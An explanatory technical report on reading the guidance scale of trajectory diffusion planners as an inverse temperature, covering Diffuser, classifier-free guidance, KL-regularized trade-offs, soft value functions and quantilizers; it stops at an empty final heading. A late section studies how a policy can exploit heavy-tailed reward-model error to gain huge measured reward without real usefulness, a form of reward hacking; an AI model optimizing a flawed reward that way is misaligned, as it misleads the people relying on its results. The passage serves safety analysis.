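# Guidance scale as inverse temperature in trajectory diffusion planners

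## What is a guided trajectory diffusion planner?

A guided trajectory diffusion planner is a program that decides how to act by generating an entire plan at once, while steering it toward higher reward. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of generative model behind many image generators, to learn what recorded behavior looks like. As the model generates a plan, a second signal pushes the plan toward high reward, and a number called the guidance scale multiplies that push. When the scale is zero, the planner imitates its data, and as the scale increases, reward has more influence on the plan.

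Researchers often interpret the guidance scale as an inverse temperature. In statistical physics, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature, so a cold system is usually in one of its lowest-energy states, while a hot one is also often found in higher-energy states. If return takes the place of negative energy, a planner at high inverse temperature would generate almost nothing but the plans with the highest return. Whether the guidance scale behaves this way depends on how the planner works.

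### Behavior as data

At every moment, a simulated robot in a maze is in some state (its position and velocity), takes some action (a force on its motors), and receives a number called the reward. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions. Its return, J(τ), is the total reward along the trajectory, often with later rewards slightly discounted. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning, as described in Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), searches for the policy with the highest expected return. A planner instead searches for a good trajectory from the robot's current state and takes the next action from that trajectory. A planner run at every state therefore also amounts to a policy.

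These planners learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without trying out actions themselves. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that the recorded behavior may be poor, yet the program still has to find a good way to act. Pure imitation would reproduce the faults. The paper also distinguishes diffusion planners from diffusion policies, which use the same kind of model to generate a single action with no lookahead. Guidance works on both, and some of the clearest theory concerns single actions, but this report is mainly about planners.

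### Noise, denoising and the score

Training a diffusion model starts with spoiling the data. The training program takes a clean trajectory x₀, shrinks it by a factor a, and adds Gaussian noise z of size σ:

x = a·x₀ + σ·z

As the noise level rises, less of the original trajectory remains, until almost none is left. A neural network takes x and the noise level as input and predicts z. Many clean trajectories could have led to the same noisy one, so the network cannot predict z exactly. Under a squared-error penalty, its best prediction is an average over all of those trajectories, weighted by how plausible each is.

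That average is worth more than it seems. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves the identity that makes the method work:

∇ log p(x) = (a·E[x₀ | x] − x) / σ²

Here p(x) is the density of noisy trajectories at that noise level. The left-hand side is the score, which means the direction in which log-density rises fastest, not a reward. The only unknown on the right-hand side is the average clean trajectory given x, so a network that can denoise can also compute the score. For a noisy plan that cuts through a maze wall, the score points toward nearby plans that look more like the recorded ones.

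To generate a sample, the program starts with pure noise and works backward through the noise levels. Each step moves the sample along the score and usually adds a little fresh noise. With exact scores and fine enough steps, the samples follow the data distribution. The distribution the model has learned is the prior, p.

### How Diffuser plans

In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) built Diffuser, the planner that most later work starts from. Diffuser represents a trajectory as a two-dimensional array with one column per timestep, stacks the state and action in each column, and denoises the whole array together. They did not generate the plan from front to back because what to do now depends on where one wants to be later.

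Diffuser needs two networks. The first is a diffusion model trained on all the recorded trajectories, regardless of reward. The second predicts the return of a noisy trajectory.

1. It observes the current state and fills the array with Gaussian noise.
2. The diffusion model computes μ, the mean of the next, slightly cleaner version of the plan.
3. The return predictor supplies ∇J(μ), the change to the plan that would raise predicted return fastest. The program draws the cleaner plan from a Gaussian with covariance Σ, centered on μ + αΣ∇J(μ) instead of on μ.
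4. It overwrites the first state in the plan with the state the robot is actually in.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4 it executes the first action, observes where the robot has ended up, and plans again from noise.

Only step 3 applies guidance, through the term αΣ∇J(μ). Without this term, the procedure would only sample plausible continuations from the current state. The factor Σ is the variance of the noise at each denoising step, so the same gradient moves a plan further at a noisy step than at a nearly clean one. The factor α is the guidance scale.

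Step 4 comes from image inpainting, where a model fills in missing pixels around known ones. The same method can fix the end of a plan as well as its beginning. In the maze tasks, Janner and colleagues fixed the start and the goal and let the model fill in the route, so Diffuser's maze results involve no return gradient and no guidance scale. The scale matters in the locomotion tasks, where simulated legged robots have to run or hop forward.

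For those tasks, Janner and colleagues planned 32 moments ahead with 20 denoising steps and set α to 0.1, except on one dataset for a one-legged hopper, where they used 0.0001. They also found that they could shorten the horizon if they lowered the scale too, such as to 0.001 for a horizon of 4 on a simulated running robot. A scale that varies a thousandfold between tasks looks more like a tuned setting than a physical constant, though a temperature can also vary that much if the units of reward vary.

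A diffusion planner uses two kinds of time. Environment time counts the moments in the robot's plan, and the return sums rewards over these moments. Denoising time counts the passes that turn noise into a clean plan, and guidance acts during these passes. Janner and colleagues write environment time as a subscript and denoising time as a superscript. "Early" in denoising means that the plan is still mostly noise, not that the moment is near in environment time. Each of the 20 denoising steps revises all 32 moments of the plan while the robot waits. If the program replans from pure noise before every action, 100 actions require 2,000 denoising steps. It can use fewer by adding a little noise to its previous plan and denoising that instead.

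Even with the guidance scale at zero, when a planner only imitates its training data, it can produce trajectories that nobody recorded, because the prior it learns is broader than the set of recordings. For example, Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight-line trajectories, and it produced V-shaped ones by joining two lines where they crossed.

### Planning as conditional sampling

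Why should adding a gradient at every step have anything to do with temperature? The argument goes through a device that Levine uses to turn control problems into problems of probability. Attach to each moment t a yes-or-no variable O_t, the "optimality variable", and stipulate that

p(O_t = 1 | state, action) = exp(reward at t)

Now ask what the trajectory probably was, given that every O_t came out as 1. By Bayes' rule the answer is the prior probability of the trajectory times the product of these factors, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum:

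p(τ | all O_t = 1) ∝ p(τ) · exp(J(τ))

The planner treats finding a good plan as conditional sampling. It draws a trajectory from the prior, given that the trajectory is optimal at every step. The same method that generates a picture given the label "dog" can therefore generate a plan given the label "optimal".

The stipulation fails when reward is positive, because exp(reward) then exceeds 1 and cannot be a probability. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) fixes this by subtracting the largest possible reward before taking the exponential. For plans of fixed length, this multiplies every trajectory's weight by the same constant, so the normalized distribution is unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to treat exp(reward) as a weight instead of a probability. Nothing so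 far requires the exponential. The best reason to use it is that the same distribution solves the problem of trading return against closeness to the data.

Levine and Diffuser share a formula but use different priors p(τ). Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions, so his p(τ) reflects only which trajectories the physics allows. Diffuser learns p(τ) from recordings, so it also reflects the habits of whoever made them. At a guidance scale of zero, Diffuser therefore imitates the recorded behavior, while Levine's model would take random actions.

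The general form of the target puts a coefficient β on the return:

q_β(τ) ∝ p(τ) · exp(βJ(τ))

This is the tilted distribution, and β is its inverse temperature. Suppose that 90 percent of the recorded trajectories take a left corridor with return 1 and the other 10 percent take a right corridor with return 3. The odds of right against left under q_β are exp(2β)/9. The right corridor has 10 percent of the probability at β = 0, 45 percent at β = 1, 86 percent at β = 2, and almost all of it at β = 5. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the same shift happens at a tenth of the β. The coefficient has units of one over reward, so comparing its values across tasks means little unless the returns are on a common scale.

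Step 3 of the algorithm follows from the target by a derivation that Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) give for images in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. There, the condition is a class label y, and a separate classifier estimates p(y | x) from noisy images. An unguided denoising step samples from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and a conditional step should sample from that Gaussian multiplied by p(y | x). If the steps are small, log p(y | x) is approximately linear over the region the Gaussian covers, with gradient g at μ. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function gives another Gaussian with the same covariance, and completing the square shows that its mean is μ + Σg. Janner and colleagues replace the class label with the optimality variables, so the gradient becomes ∇J(μ) and the mean shifts by Σ∇J(μ).

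That result has no α, which is equivalent to a multiplier of exactly 1. Dhariwal and Nichol added the multiplier to fix a practical problem. They first tried a scale of 1 on a model with no class information of its own. Their classifier gave the finished images about a 50 percent probability of belonging to the intended class, but the images didn't look like that class. Larger scales raised the probability to near 100 percent and made the images look like the intended class. They then interpreted the scale s as an exponent. Since s times the gradient of log p(y | x) is the gradient of log p(y | x)^s, scaling the gradient is like raising the likelihood to a power, which sharpens it when s is above 1.

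In planning, p(O | τ)^s becomes exp(sJ(τ)), which is the only argument so far for reading the guidance scale as an inverse temperature. Diffuser's α is the scale s, and the proposal is that s = β. It is still only a proposal because the power rule holds for a likelihood at one fixed noise level, while β applies to finished plans. Diffuser's predicted return for a noisy plan is also not quite the quantity an exact calculation requires.

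### Guidance without a return predictor

The other common method, classifier-free guidance, needs no separate predictor. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced it for images. A single network trains on labeled examples, with some labels blanked out at random, so it learns both a conditional and an unconditional score. At generation time, the program starts from the unconditional score and adds s times the difference between the two. If both scores are exact, Bayes' rule implies that this difference is the gradient of the log-likelihood of the label, which is what a perfect classifier would supply. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to planning with the Decision Diffuser. This model trains on trajectories labeled with their returns, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and conditions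 on a return of 1 when planning. It generates only the states, and a second network infers the action that leads from each state to the next.

The tilt here is p(y | τ)^s, the likelihood of the label raised to the power s, and it agrees with exp(βJ) only if that likelihood is exponential in return. If p(y | τ) is proportional to exp(cJ(τ)) for some constant c, then β = cs and the scale is an inverse temperature up to a change of units. The optimality variable is a label of this kind, but most labels used in practice are not. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, guide single actions with a yes-or-no label that marks whether an action does at least as well as the data's average in that state. The likelihood of this label is either one or zero, and raising it to a positive power doesn't change it, so in the ideal case every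 positive scale should give the same result. They point this out, but report that varying the scale improved performance anyway. The scale therefore has some effect in a real sampler that the ideal tilt does not account for.

A planner can also pursue return without guidance, by generating many plans at a guidance scale of zero and keeping the one that a learned critic scores highest. Lu and colleagues, who trained over 6,000 diffusion models to compare design choices, found that this method did best overall, though it fell slightly behind classifier-free guidance in a simulated kitchen where most of the recorded behavior was mediocre. They suspect that selection works better when the data already contain many near-optimal trajectories. The guidance scale therefore controls only one of the ways that reward can influence a plan, and a planner with its scale at zero may still select strongly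 for return.

### One notation for several papers

Papers use the same formulas, but their notation varies widely. From here on, s is the number that multiplies the guidance term during sampling, so s = 0 gives the unguided prior. Most papers use this convention, including the textbook treatment in *Generative Models* (2026), where a value of 1 gives the ordinary conditional model and larger values extrapolate beyond it. Ho and Salimans assign zero to the conditional model instead, so their w is s − 1, and a weight of 2 in a paper that follows them means s = 3.

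| Work | Letter for the scale | Value at the unguided prior | Value at the plain conditional target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhariwal and Nichol | s | 0 | 1 |
| Janner and colleagues | α | 0 | 1 |
| Ho and Salimans | w | −1 | 0 |
| Ajay and colleagues | ω | 0 | 1 |
| Frans and colleagues | w | 0 | 1 |
| *Generative Models* | λ | 0 | 1 |
| Lu | β | 0 | 1 |

Even the row for Dhariwal and Nichol needs care, because they also apply classifier guidance to a model already conditioned on the class. In that case, a scale of zero gives the conditional model.

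In this report, β is always the inverse temperature, the coefficient on return in q_β, so a larger β means more weight on return. Frans and colleagues use β for the penalty on moving away from the data, which puts it in the denominator and makes it a temperature. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) also uses β as a temperature, in exp(reward/β). Lu's lecture notes use β for the inverse temperature of the tilted target and, a page later, for the strength of classifier-free guidance. As Lu points out, for a conditional target the two agree only at β = 1. Other authors write the temperature as τ, which in this report always means a trajectory.

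The word "temperature" also has a meaning unrelated to β. Ajay and colleagues use "low-temperature sampling" to mean shrinking the random noise that the sampler adds at each denoising step. They call the shrinking factor α, which is Diffuser's letter for the guidance scale, and they found that the method gave better plans. Less noise makes the samples less varied, but it puts no extra weight on return and does not sample from q_β. Ho and Salimans note that the same method produces blurry pictures in image models, which is part of why guidance came into use.

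Treating the guidance scale s and the inverse temperature β as separate quantities leaves two questions open. The first is whether raising s moves a planner smoothly from imitating its data to maximizing return. It would if s equaled β and behavior changed gradually with β. The second is whether agency begins at some value of s, so that below it the planner only reproduces recorded behavior, and above it the best way to predict the planner is to assume that it pursues a goal.

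## Why does trading return against closeness to the data give an inverse temperature?

The previous section derived the weight exp(βJ) by assuming that a step is optimal with probability exp(reward). The same distribution also solves an optimization problem without optimality variables, and that problem explains where the temperature comes from.

### The trade-off and its solution

Return alone is a poor objective for a planner that learns from recordings. Its return predictor is reliable only near its training data, so a plan far from anything recorded may score well simply because the predictor is wrong about it. The usual remedy is to charge the planner for moving away from the prior. The charge is the KL divergence,

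KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(τ)/p(τ))]

where E_q means the average over plans drawn from q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when q equals p, positive otherwise, and infinite if q gives any probability to plans that p rules out. A planner that always produced one plan with prior probability 1/100 would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its prior. For small divergences, Lu gives a conversion into ordinary probabilities: no event can differ in probability between q and p by more than √(KL/2). A tenth of a nat therefore changes no probability by more than 0.22. Above 2 nats the limit exceeds 1 and is useless.

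The problem is to choose the distribution q that maximizes

E_q[J] − (1/β)·KL(q‖p)

so 1/β is the price of a nat, in units of return. To solve it, write the tilted distribution with its normalizer, q_β = p·exp(βJ)/Z_β, where Z_β = E_p[exp(βJ)]. Then measure how far an arbitrary q is from q_β. Since log q_β = log p + βJ − log Z_β,

KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β·E_q[J] + log Z_β

Dividing by β and rearranging gives

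E_q[J] − (1/β)·KL(q‖p) = (1/β)·log Z_β − (1/β)·KL(q‖q_β)

The left-hand side is the objective. On the right, the first term does not depend on q, and the second subtracts a quantity that is never negative and is zero only when q = q_β. The tilted distribution q_β is therefore the unique maximizer, with value (1/β)·log Z_β. This argument, which appears in Lu's lecture notes, needs no calculus and assumes only that Z_β is finite.

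The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. A different measure of closeness to the data would give a different distribution, and β would no longer be an inverse temperature.

The same trade-off appears in physics with the signs reversed. A system in contact with a heat bath at temperature T (in units of energy) follows the Boltzmann distribution, proportional to exp(−energy/T). This distribution minimizes the free energy, which is the average energy minus T times the entropy. If the energy is −J and the prior is uniform over N plans, then KL(q‖p) is ln N minus the entropy of q, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing free energy at T = 1/β. If the prior is not uniform, a plan with nine times the prior probability of another acts like an energy level with nine times as many states.

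The analogy is mathematical, since a planner has no heat bath and someone has to choose β. Ortega and Braun (2012) offer an interpretation without heat in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. A decision-maker starts with default behavior and is penalized for the computation needed to depart from it. Without that penalty, the decision-maker simply maximizes expected utility.

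### From noisy control to recorded data

In control theory the temperature was at first a real physical quantity, the noise in the system. Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, studied systems that random disturbances push around and that a controller can push back, at a cost that grows with the square of the push. Kappen assumed that noise and control act in the same directions, and that pushing is expensive where there is little noise. The lowest expected cost from a given state is then

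−λ·log E[exp(−path cost/λ)]

where the average runs over the paths the system would take with no control at all. Apart from the sign, this is (1/β)·log Z_β with λ = 1/β. Kappen read the expression as a free energy, with λ as the temperature, and in the simplest case λ is the noise variance multiplied by the price of control. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) dates the result to 2005 and follows its later use in robot learning.

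Kappen illustrates this with a spider that can walk home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. The bridge is shorter, so a sober spider should take it, but a drunk one should walk around the lake because it may sway off the bridge into the water. In terms of free energy, the bridge has the best single path, but the route around the lake has many more acceptable paths, and their number matters more as the temperature rises.

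Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, built the KL divergence into the control problem itself. Without control, the system follows its "passive dynamics", for instance a random walk. The controller can change the transition probabilities freely, but its objective adds the KL divergence from the passive dynamics to the cost of the states it visits. For example, suppose a fair coin has a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin alone gives an average cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time gives a total of ln 2, or 0.69, all from the KL term. The minimum total is 0.38, reached by biasing the coin so that heads has probability 0.27. This optimum is still random, and it is the tilted distribution at β = 1.

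Todorov worked one transition at a time. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the control cost as a single KL divergence between distributions over whole trajectories, which is the form a trajectory planner needs. In one of their examples, a controller has to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions, one block at a time. Under the optimal distribution, the first block moves left or right with equal probability. This is because tilting multiplies the odds between two plans by exp(β × difference in return), so plans with equal returns keep their prior odds however large β is.

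So far the reference behavior was what a system does when nobody controls it. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, replaced it with data. They maximize expected return subject to a limit ε on the KL divergence from the observed states and actions, because a policy chosen purely for its return tends to exploit gaps in the data. Here the designer chooses a budget in nats instead of a price per nat, and the temperature comes out of the calculation. For plans with known returns, it is the η that minimizes

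η·ε + η·log E_p[exp(J/η)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives KL(q_β‖p) = ε with β = 1/η, so the KL limit ε and the penalty weight η are two ways to specify the same distribution. Their own algorithm works on single steps and replaces J with the reward plus the change in estimated future value.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) start from a similar constraint in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, but found that a fixed temperature also works. They train a policy by ordinary supervised learning on recorded actions, weighting each by exp(advantage/temperature), where the advantage is how much the return exceeded the average from that state. They cap the weights because some become so large that training breaks down.

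Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same trade-off in each state, with β as an explicit inverse temperature. They observe that a guided diffusion model could sample the solution, which is the recorded behavior multiplied by exp(β × estimated future return). These last three methods tilt the choice of action in a state, while a trajectory planner tilts the whole plan, which is not equivalent in a random environment.

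### What raising β buys

Two derivatives describe the effect of β. Write E_β and Var_β for the mean and variance under q_β. Differentiating log Z_β once gives the expected return, and differentiating again gives the variance:

d E_β[J]/dβ = Var_β(J)

The KL divergence of the tilted distribution is β·E_β[J] − log Z_β. Differentiating this, the two terms in E_β[J] cancel, which leaves

d KL(q_β‖p)/dβ = β·Var_β(J)

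A variance cannot be negative, so in the ideal case raising β never lowers the expected return. The expected return stops rising only when all plans with nonzero probability have the same return. Dividing the rate at which expected return changes with β by the rate at which divergence from the data changes with β shows that expected return rises by 1/β per additional nat of divergence. This agrees with the original objective, which subtracts a penalty of 1/β per nat, because at the optimum the return gained from a small increase in divergence equals the added penalty.

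A small β raises expected return with little departure from the data. Near β = 0, expected return rises by about β times the variance of return under the prior, while KL rises by only about β²/2 times that variance. Halving a small β therefore halves the gain in return but cuts the KL to a quarter.

Suppose a planner can produce three kinds of plan. Plan A makes up most of the recordings, with prior probability 0.90 and return 0. Plan B has prior probability 0.09 and return 1, and plan C has prior probability 0.01 and return 2.

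| β | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Expected return | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 1.81 | 3.67 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.61 |

Raising β from 1 to 2 increases the expected return by 0.51 and the KL divergence from the prior by 0.79 nats. This is a gain of 0.64 per nat, between the rates of 1 at β = 1 and 1/2 at β = 2. Raising β from 4 toward infinity adds up to 0.19 to the return and 0.93 nats to the divergence, or 0.20 per nat. The divergence approaches ln 100 because the planner ends up always choosing a plan with prior probability 1/100.

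As β increases, plan B first gains probability and then loses it. The logarithm of a plan's probability changes with β at the rate J(τ) − E_β[J], so a plan gains probability only while its return is above the current average. The average reaches B's return of 1 at β ≈ 2.25, where B's probability peaks at 0.32. In this example, the variance of the returns is also largest there, so expected return rises fastest at that point. The rise is gradual here but can be nearly sudden with other priors and returns. Equal increases in β therefore do not produce equal changes in behavior, even with an ideal sampler.

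No distribution at least as close to the prior as q_β has a higher expected return, because it would then also score higher on the objective, which q_β maximizes. The tilted distributions therefore give the highest expected return available at each distance from the data. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes such a curve as a family of bounded-optimal agents, each doing as well as it can with a limited capacity to process information. For the three plans, a KL budget of 1 nat corresponds to β ≈ 2.06 and an expected return of 0.87. A budget above 4.61 nats does not limit the expected return.

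As β goes to infinity, sampling turns into optimization. Todorov used this to find shortest paths in a map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes. The passive dynamics were a random walk, and every step that did not start at the destination had a cost of ρ. Since ρ multiplies all the costs, it plays the role of β. At ρ = 40, dividing the optimal total cost by ρ and rounding down gave the exact shortest path length in every case, about five times faster than dynamic programming, the standard method. A much larger ρ caused numerical problems because numbers of the order of exp(−ρ) became too small for the computer to represent, so a program may have to stop short of the infinite-β limit even though that limit is mathematically well defined.

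### Shifting without narrowing

Whether plans become more alike as β rises depends on the shape of the return, even though cooling a physical system usually makes it less random. Suppose a single number x, such as a robot's average speed, describes a plan and has a Gaussian prior with mean m and variance v.

If return is linear, J = cx, the result is another Gaussian, as with a guided denoising step, with mean m + βcv and the same variance v. The planner goes faster on average as β rises, but its speeds vary as much as before. The variance of return stays at c²v, so expected return rises with β at a constant rate, without limit, while KL grows as β²c²v/2. With m = 0 and v = c = 1, setting β = 9 centers the plans nine standard deviations from the middle of the data. The formula is still correct there, but the recordings used to train the model and the return predictor contain nothing like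 those plans.

Now let return be quadratic, with its peak at a target speed g, so that J = −(k/2)(x − g)². The tilted distribution is again Gaussian, with

variance = v/(1 + βkv)

mean = (m + βkvg)/(1 + βkv)

Raising β now both moves the distribution toward the target and narrows it. With m = 0, v = k = 1 and g = 3, increasing β from 1 to 9 moves the mean from 1.5 to 2.7 and reduces the variance from 0.5 to 0.1.

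The spread of plans is therefore not a reliable sign of whether β is high or low. A reward for moving forward is closer to the linear case, at least within the range of speeds in the data, while a reward for reaching a given point is closer to the quadratic case.

### Units and support

The value of β alone doesn't show how hard a planner is optimizing, because β has units of one over reward, as the corridor example in the previous section showed. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) describes the inverse temperature as a conversion factor between units of information and units of utility. Both the KL divergence in nats and β multiplied by the spread of returns can be compared across tasks.

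The prior sets a second limit, because q_β is zero wherever p is zero, whatever the return. Todorov forbids the controller from using any transition that the passive dynamics rule out, and counts this as an advantage because it stops the controller from jumping straight to the goal. A diffusion planner benefits in the same way when its prior excludes plans that pass through walls. But the prior may also exclude an excellent plan because nobody recorded anything like it. No value of β can recover that plan, since even a large β finds only the best plan within the prior's support.

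Plans that the prior makes rare but not impossible are recoverable at a price. A better plan τ* becomes more probable than a plan τ once

β > log(p(τ)/p(τ*)) / (J(τ*) − J(τ))

Suppose a fourth plan had return 3 and a prior probability of one in a million. It would become more likely than plan C only once β exceeded about 9.2. By then plan A's probability would be close to zero, and the outcome would depend on whether the diffusion model had learned the one-in-a-million probability correctly. A network's estimate of that probability could easily be off by a factor of a hundred, which would move the crossing point by 4.6 in either direction.

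Peters and colleagues saw a related dependence on the starting distribution when they trained a simulated robot to choose among table tennis strokes. Starting from a policy that succeeded about 24 percent of the time, the method sometimes settled prematurely at a success rate of about 39 percent. Starting from a better policy, it reached up to about 59 percent. The method repeats its update, and each new policy generates the data for the next. If the returns stayed fixed, k rounds at inverse temperature β would give weights of exp(kβJ), the same as a single round at kβ. Repetition helps mainly because fresh data correct the estimates between rounds, and an offline planner collects none.

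### When no tilted distribution exists

The derivation assumed that Z_β is finite. This always holds when returns are bounded, as they are for plans of fixed length with bounded rewards. If returns are unbounded, Z_β can be infinite. In the Gaussian example, let the return be J = (k/2)x², so that the return increases with speed in either direction. The tilted variance is v/(1 − βkv), which grows without limit as β approaches 1/(kv), and at or above that value there is no tilted distribution to sample.

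A return is heavy-tailed under the prior if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For every x, the normalizer Z_β is at least exp(βx) times that probability. With a heavy tail, this product grows without limit for any β above zero, so Z_β is infinite and only β = 0, which is pure imitation of the data, gives a valid distribution.

The optimization problem fails at the same time. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. The construction moves a little probability very far into the tail. For example, if the return exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, the average return is 1.5. Raising the probability of a return above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴, and shrinking the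 other probabilities slightly to make room, increases the average return by about 150 with a KL divergence of only about 0.003 nats. A higher threshold can give a larger increase for even less KL divergence, so the objective has no maximum, however large the penalty per nat.

Kwa and colleagues study this because measured reward contains errors. They consider language models trained on a learned reward with a KL penalty, whose weight they call β (1/β in this report's notation). They split the measured reward into true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, some policies achieve enormous measured reward at almost no KL while being no more useful than the original model, so staying close to the data offers no protection. A learned return predictor that very occasionally overestimates by a huge amount could cause a similar problem in a planner. Its outputs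 may be bounded, but if the bound is large enough, the infinite case is the better guide.

Their evidence suggests that this doesn't usually happen. When they scored 16,000 responses from a language model with an open reward model, the rewards were roughly normally distributed, so their tail was light. They also searched for adversarial inputs with unusually high reward. Mixing the best one they found into 1 percent of the model's outputs would move the output distribution 13.35 nats from the original and raise the average reward by only 0.026. However, they did not search every possible input, and planners' return predictors are a different kind of model.

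With light-tailed errors, true utility provably grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, if the error is also independent of true utility and utility has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward has errors only where utility lies between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. Yet nearly all outputs with extremely high measured reward have utility in that range and a large positive error, and their average utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but an output with higher utility needs a smaller error to reach the same reward, so outputs near the top of the range dominate.) An offline planner's predictor is probably least accurate on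 plans unlike the data, so I would expect its errors usually to depend on utility in some way.

### How much likelier can a bad plan become?

When returns are bounded, q_β comes with a guarantee that does not depend on the errors being well behaved. Let A be any event, such as "the plan hits a person", and let J_max and J_min be the highest and lowest possible returns. The tilt multiplies the probability of A by

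q_β(A)/p(A) = E_p[exp(βJ) | A] / Z_β

The numerator is an average of numbers no larger than exp(βJ_max). The denominator is an average of numbers no smaller than exp(βJ_min). Therefore

q_β(A) ≤ exp(β(J_max − J_min))·p(A)

The same factor limits how much the expected value of any nonnegative cost can grow, including costs left out of the return. The limit also holds when J is a faulty estimate, as long as J_max and J_min are the estimate's maximum and minimum. In the three-plan example, the limit at β = 1 is a factor of 7.4, and plan C becomes 6.1 times likelier. At β = 2 the limit is 55 and the actual factor is 26. At β = 4 the limit is nearly 3,000, which is uninformative for an event with prior probability 0.01, because such an event cannot become more than 100 times likelier.

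A quantilizer provides this kind of guarantee more directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a safer alternative to maximizing expected utility, and *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes the idea. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f of a base distribution, such as what a person might do. Every action in that fraction becomes 1/f times as likely as before, and every other action gets probability zero. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/f times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for the top 10 percent and 100 times for the top 1 percent. This factor depends only on f, so the bound requires no reward scale or limit on returns.

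A quantilizer with f = 0.1 chooses plan B 90 percent of the time and plan C 10 percent. Its expected return is 1.1, and its KL divergence from the prior is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A tilted distribution with the same KL divergence has β ≈ 2.88 and a higher expected return of 1.40, but it makes plan C 56 times likelier than under the prior, compared with 10 times for the quantilizer. For the formula above to guarantee that the tilted distribution makes no plan more than 10 times likelier, β can be at most 1.15, which lowers the expected return to 0.38.

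The tilted distribution gives the highest expected return for a given KL divergence from the data. Because KL is an average over plans, it can stay small even when a few rare plans become much more likely. The quantilizer gives the highest expected return for a given cap on how much more likely any plan can become. The cap is the better constraint if the main worry is a rare disaster that the return does not measure. Peng and colleagues cap their exponential weights, which is a compromise between the two methods, though they introduced the cap to keep training stable.

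Both guarantees weaken when a system makes many decisions, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A planner that replans before every action draws a new plan each time. If each draw can make an action at most twice as likely as under the prior, a particular sequence of 100 actions can still become up to 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

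## Is a tilted distribution over trajectories the same as an optimal policy?

To act on q_β, a robot draws a plan from it and takes the plan's first action, and the environment then determines the next state. This procedure defines a policy. The previous section showed that q_β is the best distribution over plans, but not that this policy is the best one. The policy is optimal for the same trade-off between return and KL divergence if the environment is deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result, but in a random environment it can do worse than imitation.

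### When every action has one outcome

The prior probability of a trajectory is the product, over its steps, of π₀(a|s), the probability of action a in state s in the recorded behavior, and the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. In a deterministic environment the second probability is always 1 or 0, so two distributions over possible trajectories can differ only in their actions. Choosing the best distribution over trajectories is then the same problem as choosing the best policy.

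The solution comes from working backward from the end of the task. Let V_t(s) be the highest expected return, minus the KL penalty, that any policy can get from state s at moment t onward, with V equal to zero after the last moment. Then

Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_{t+1}(next state)

V_t(s) = (1/β)·log Σ_a π₀(a|s)·exp(βQ_t(s,a))

and the optimal policy takes action a with probability π₀(a|s)·exp(β(Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))). Unrolling the recursion shows that exp(βV_t(s)) is the prior average of exp(β × rewards still to come). Under q_β, the probability of a first action is proportional to π₀(a|s) times that same average over the trajectories that begin with a, so the two policies agree. Levine derives the recursion for a uniform prior and calls V and Q "soft" value functions, because V lies between the average of Q over actions and its maximum. It approaches the average as β goes to zero and the maximum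 as β goes to infinity.

Suppose a robot at a fork can go right for a return of 1, or left to a second fork, where one branch gives a return of 2 and the other gives 0. The recorded robots split evenly at both forks, so left and right have the same average return in the data. At β = 1, however, the second fork has V = 1.43, and the optimal policy goes left 61 percent of the time. The extra 0.43 is justified because the robot will take the better branch at the second fork 88 percent of the time.

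### Replanning and the moving horizon

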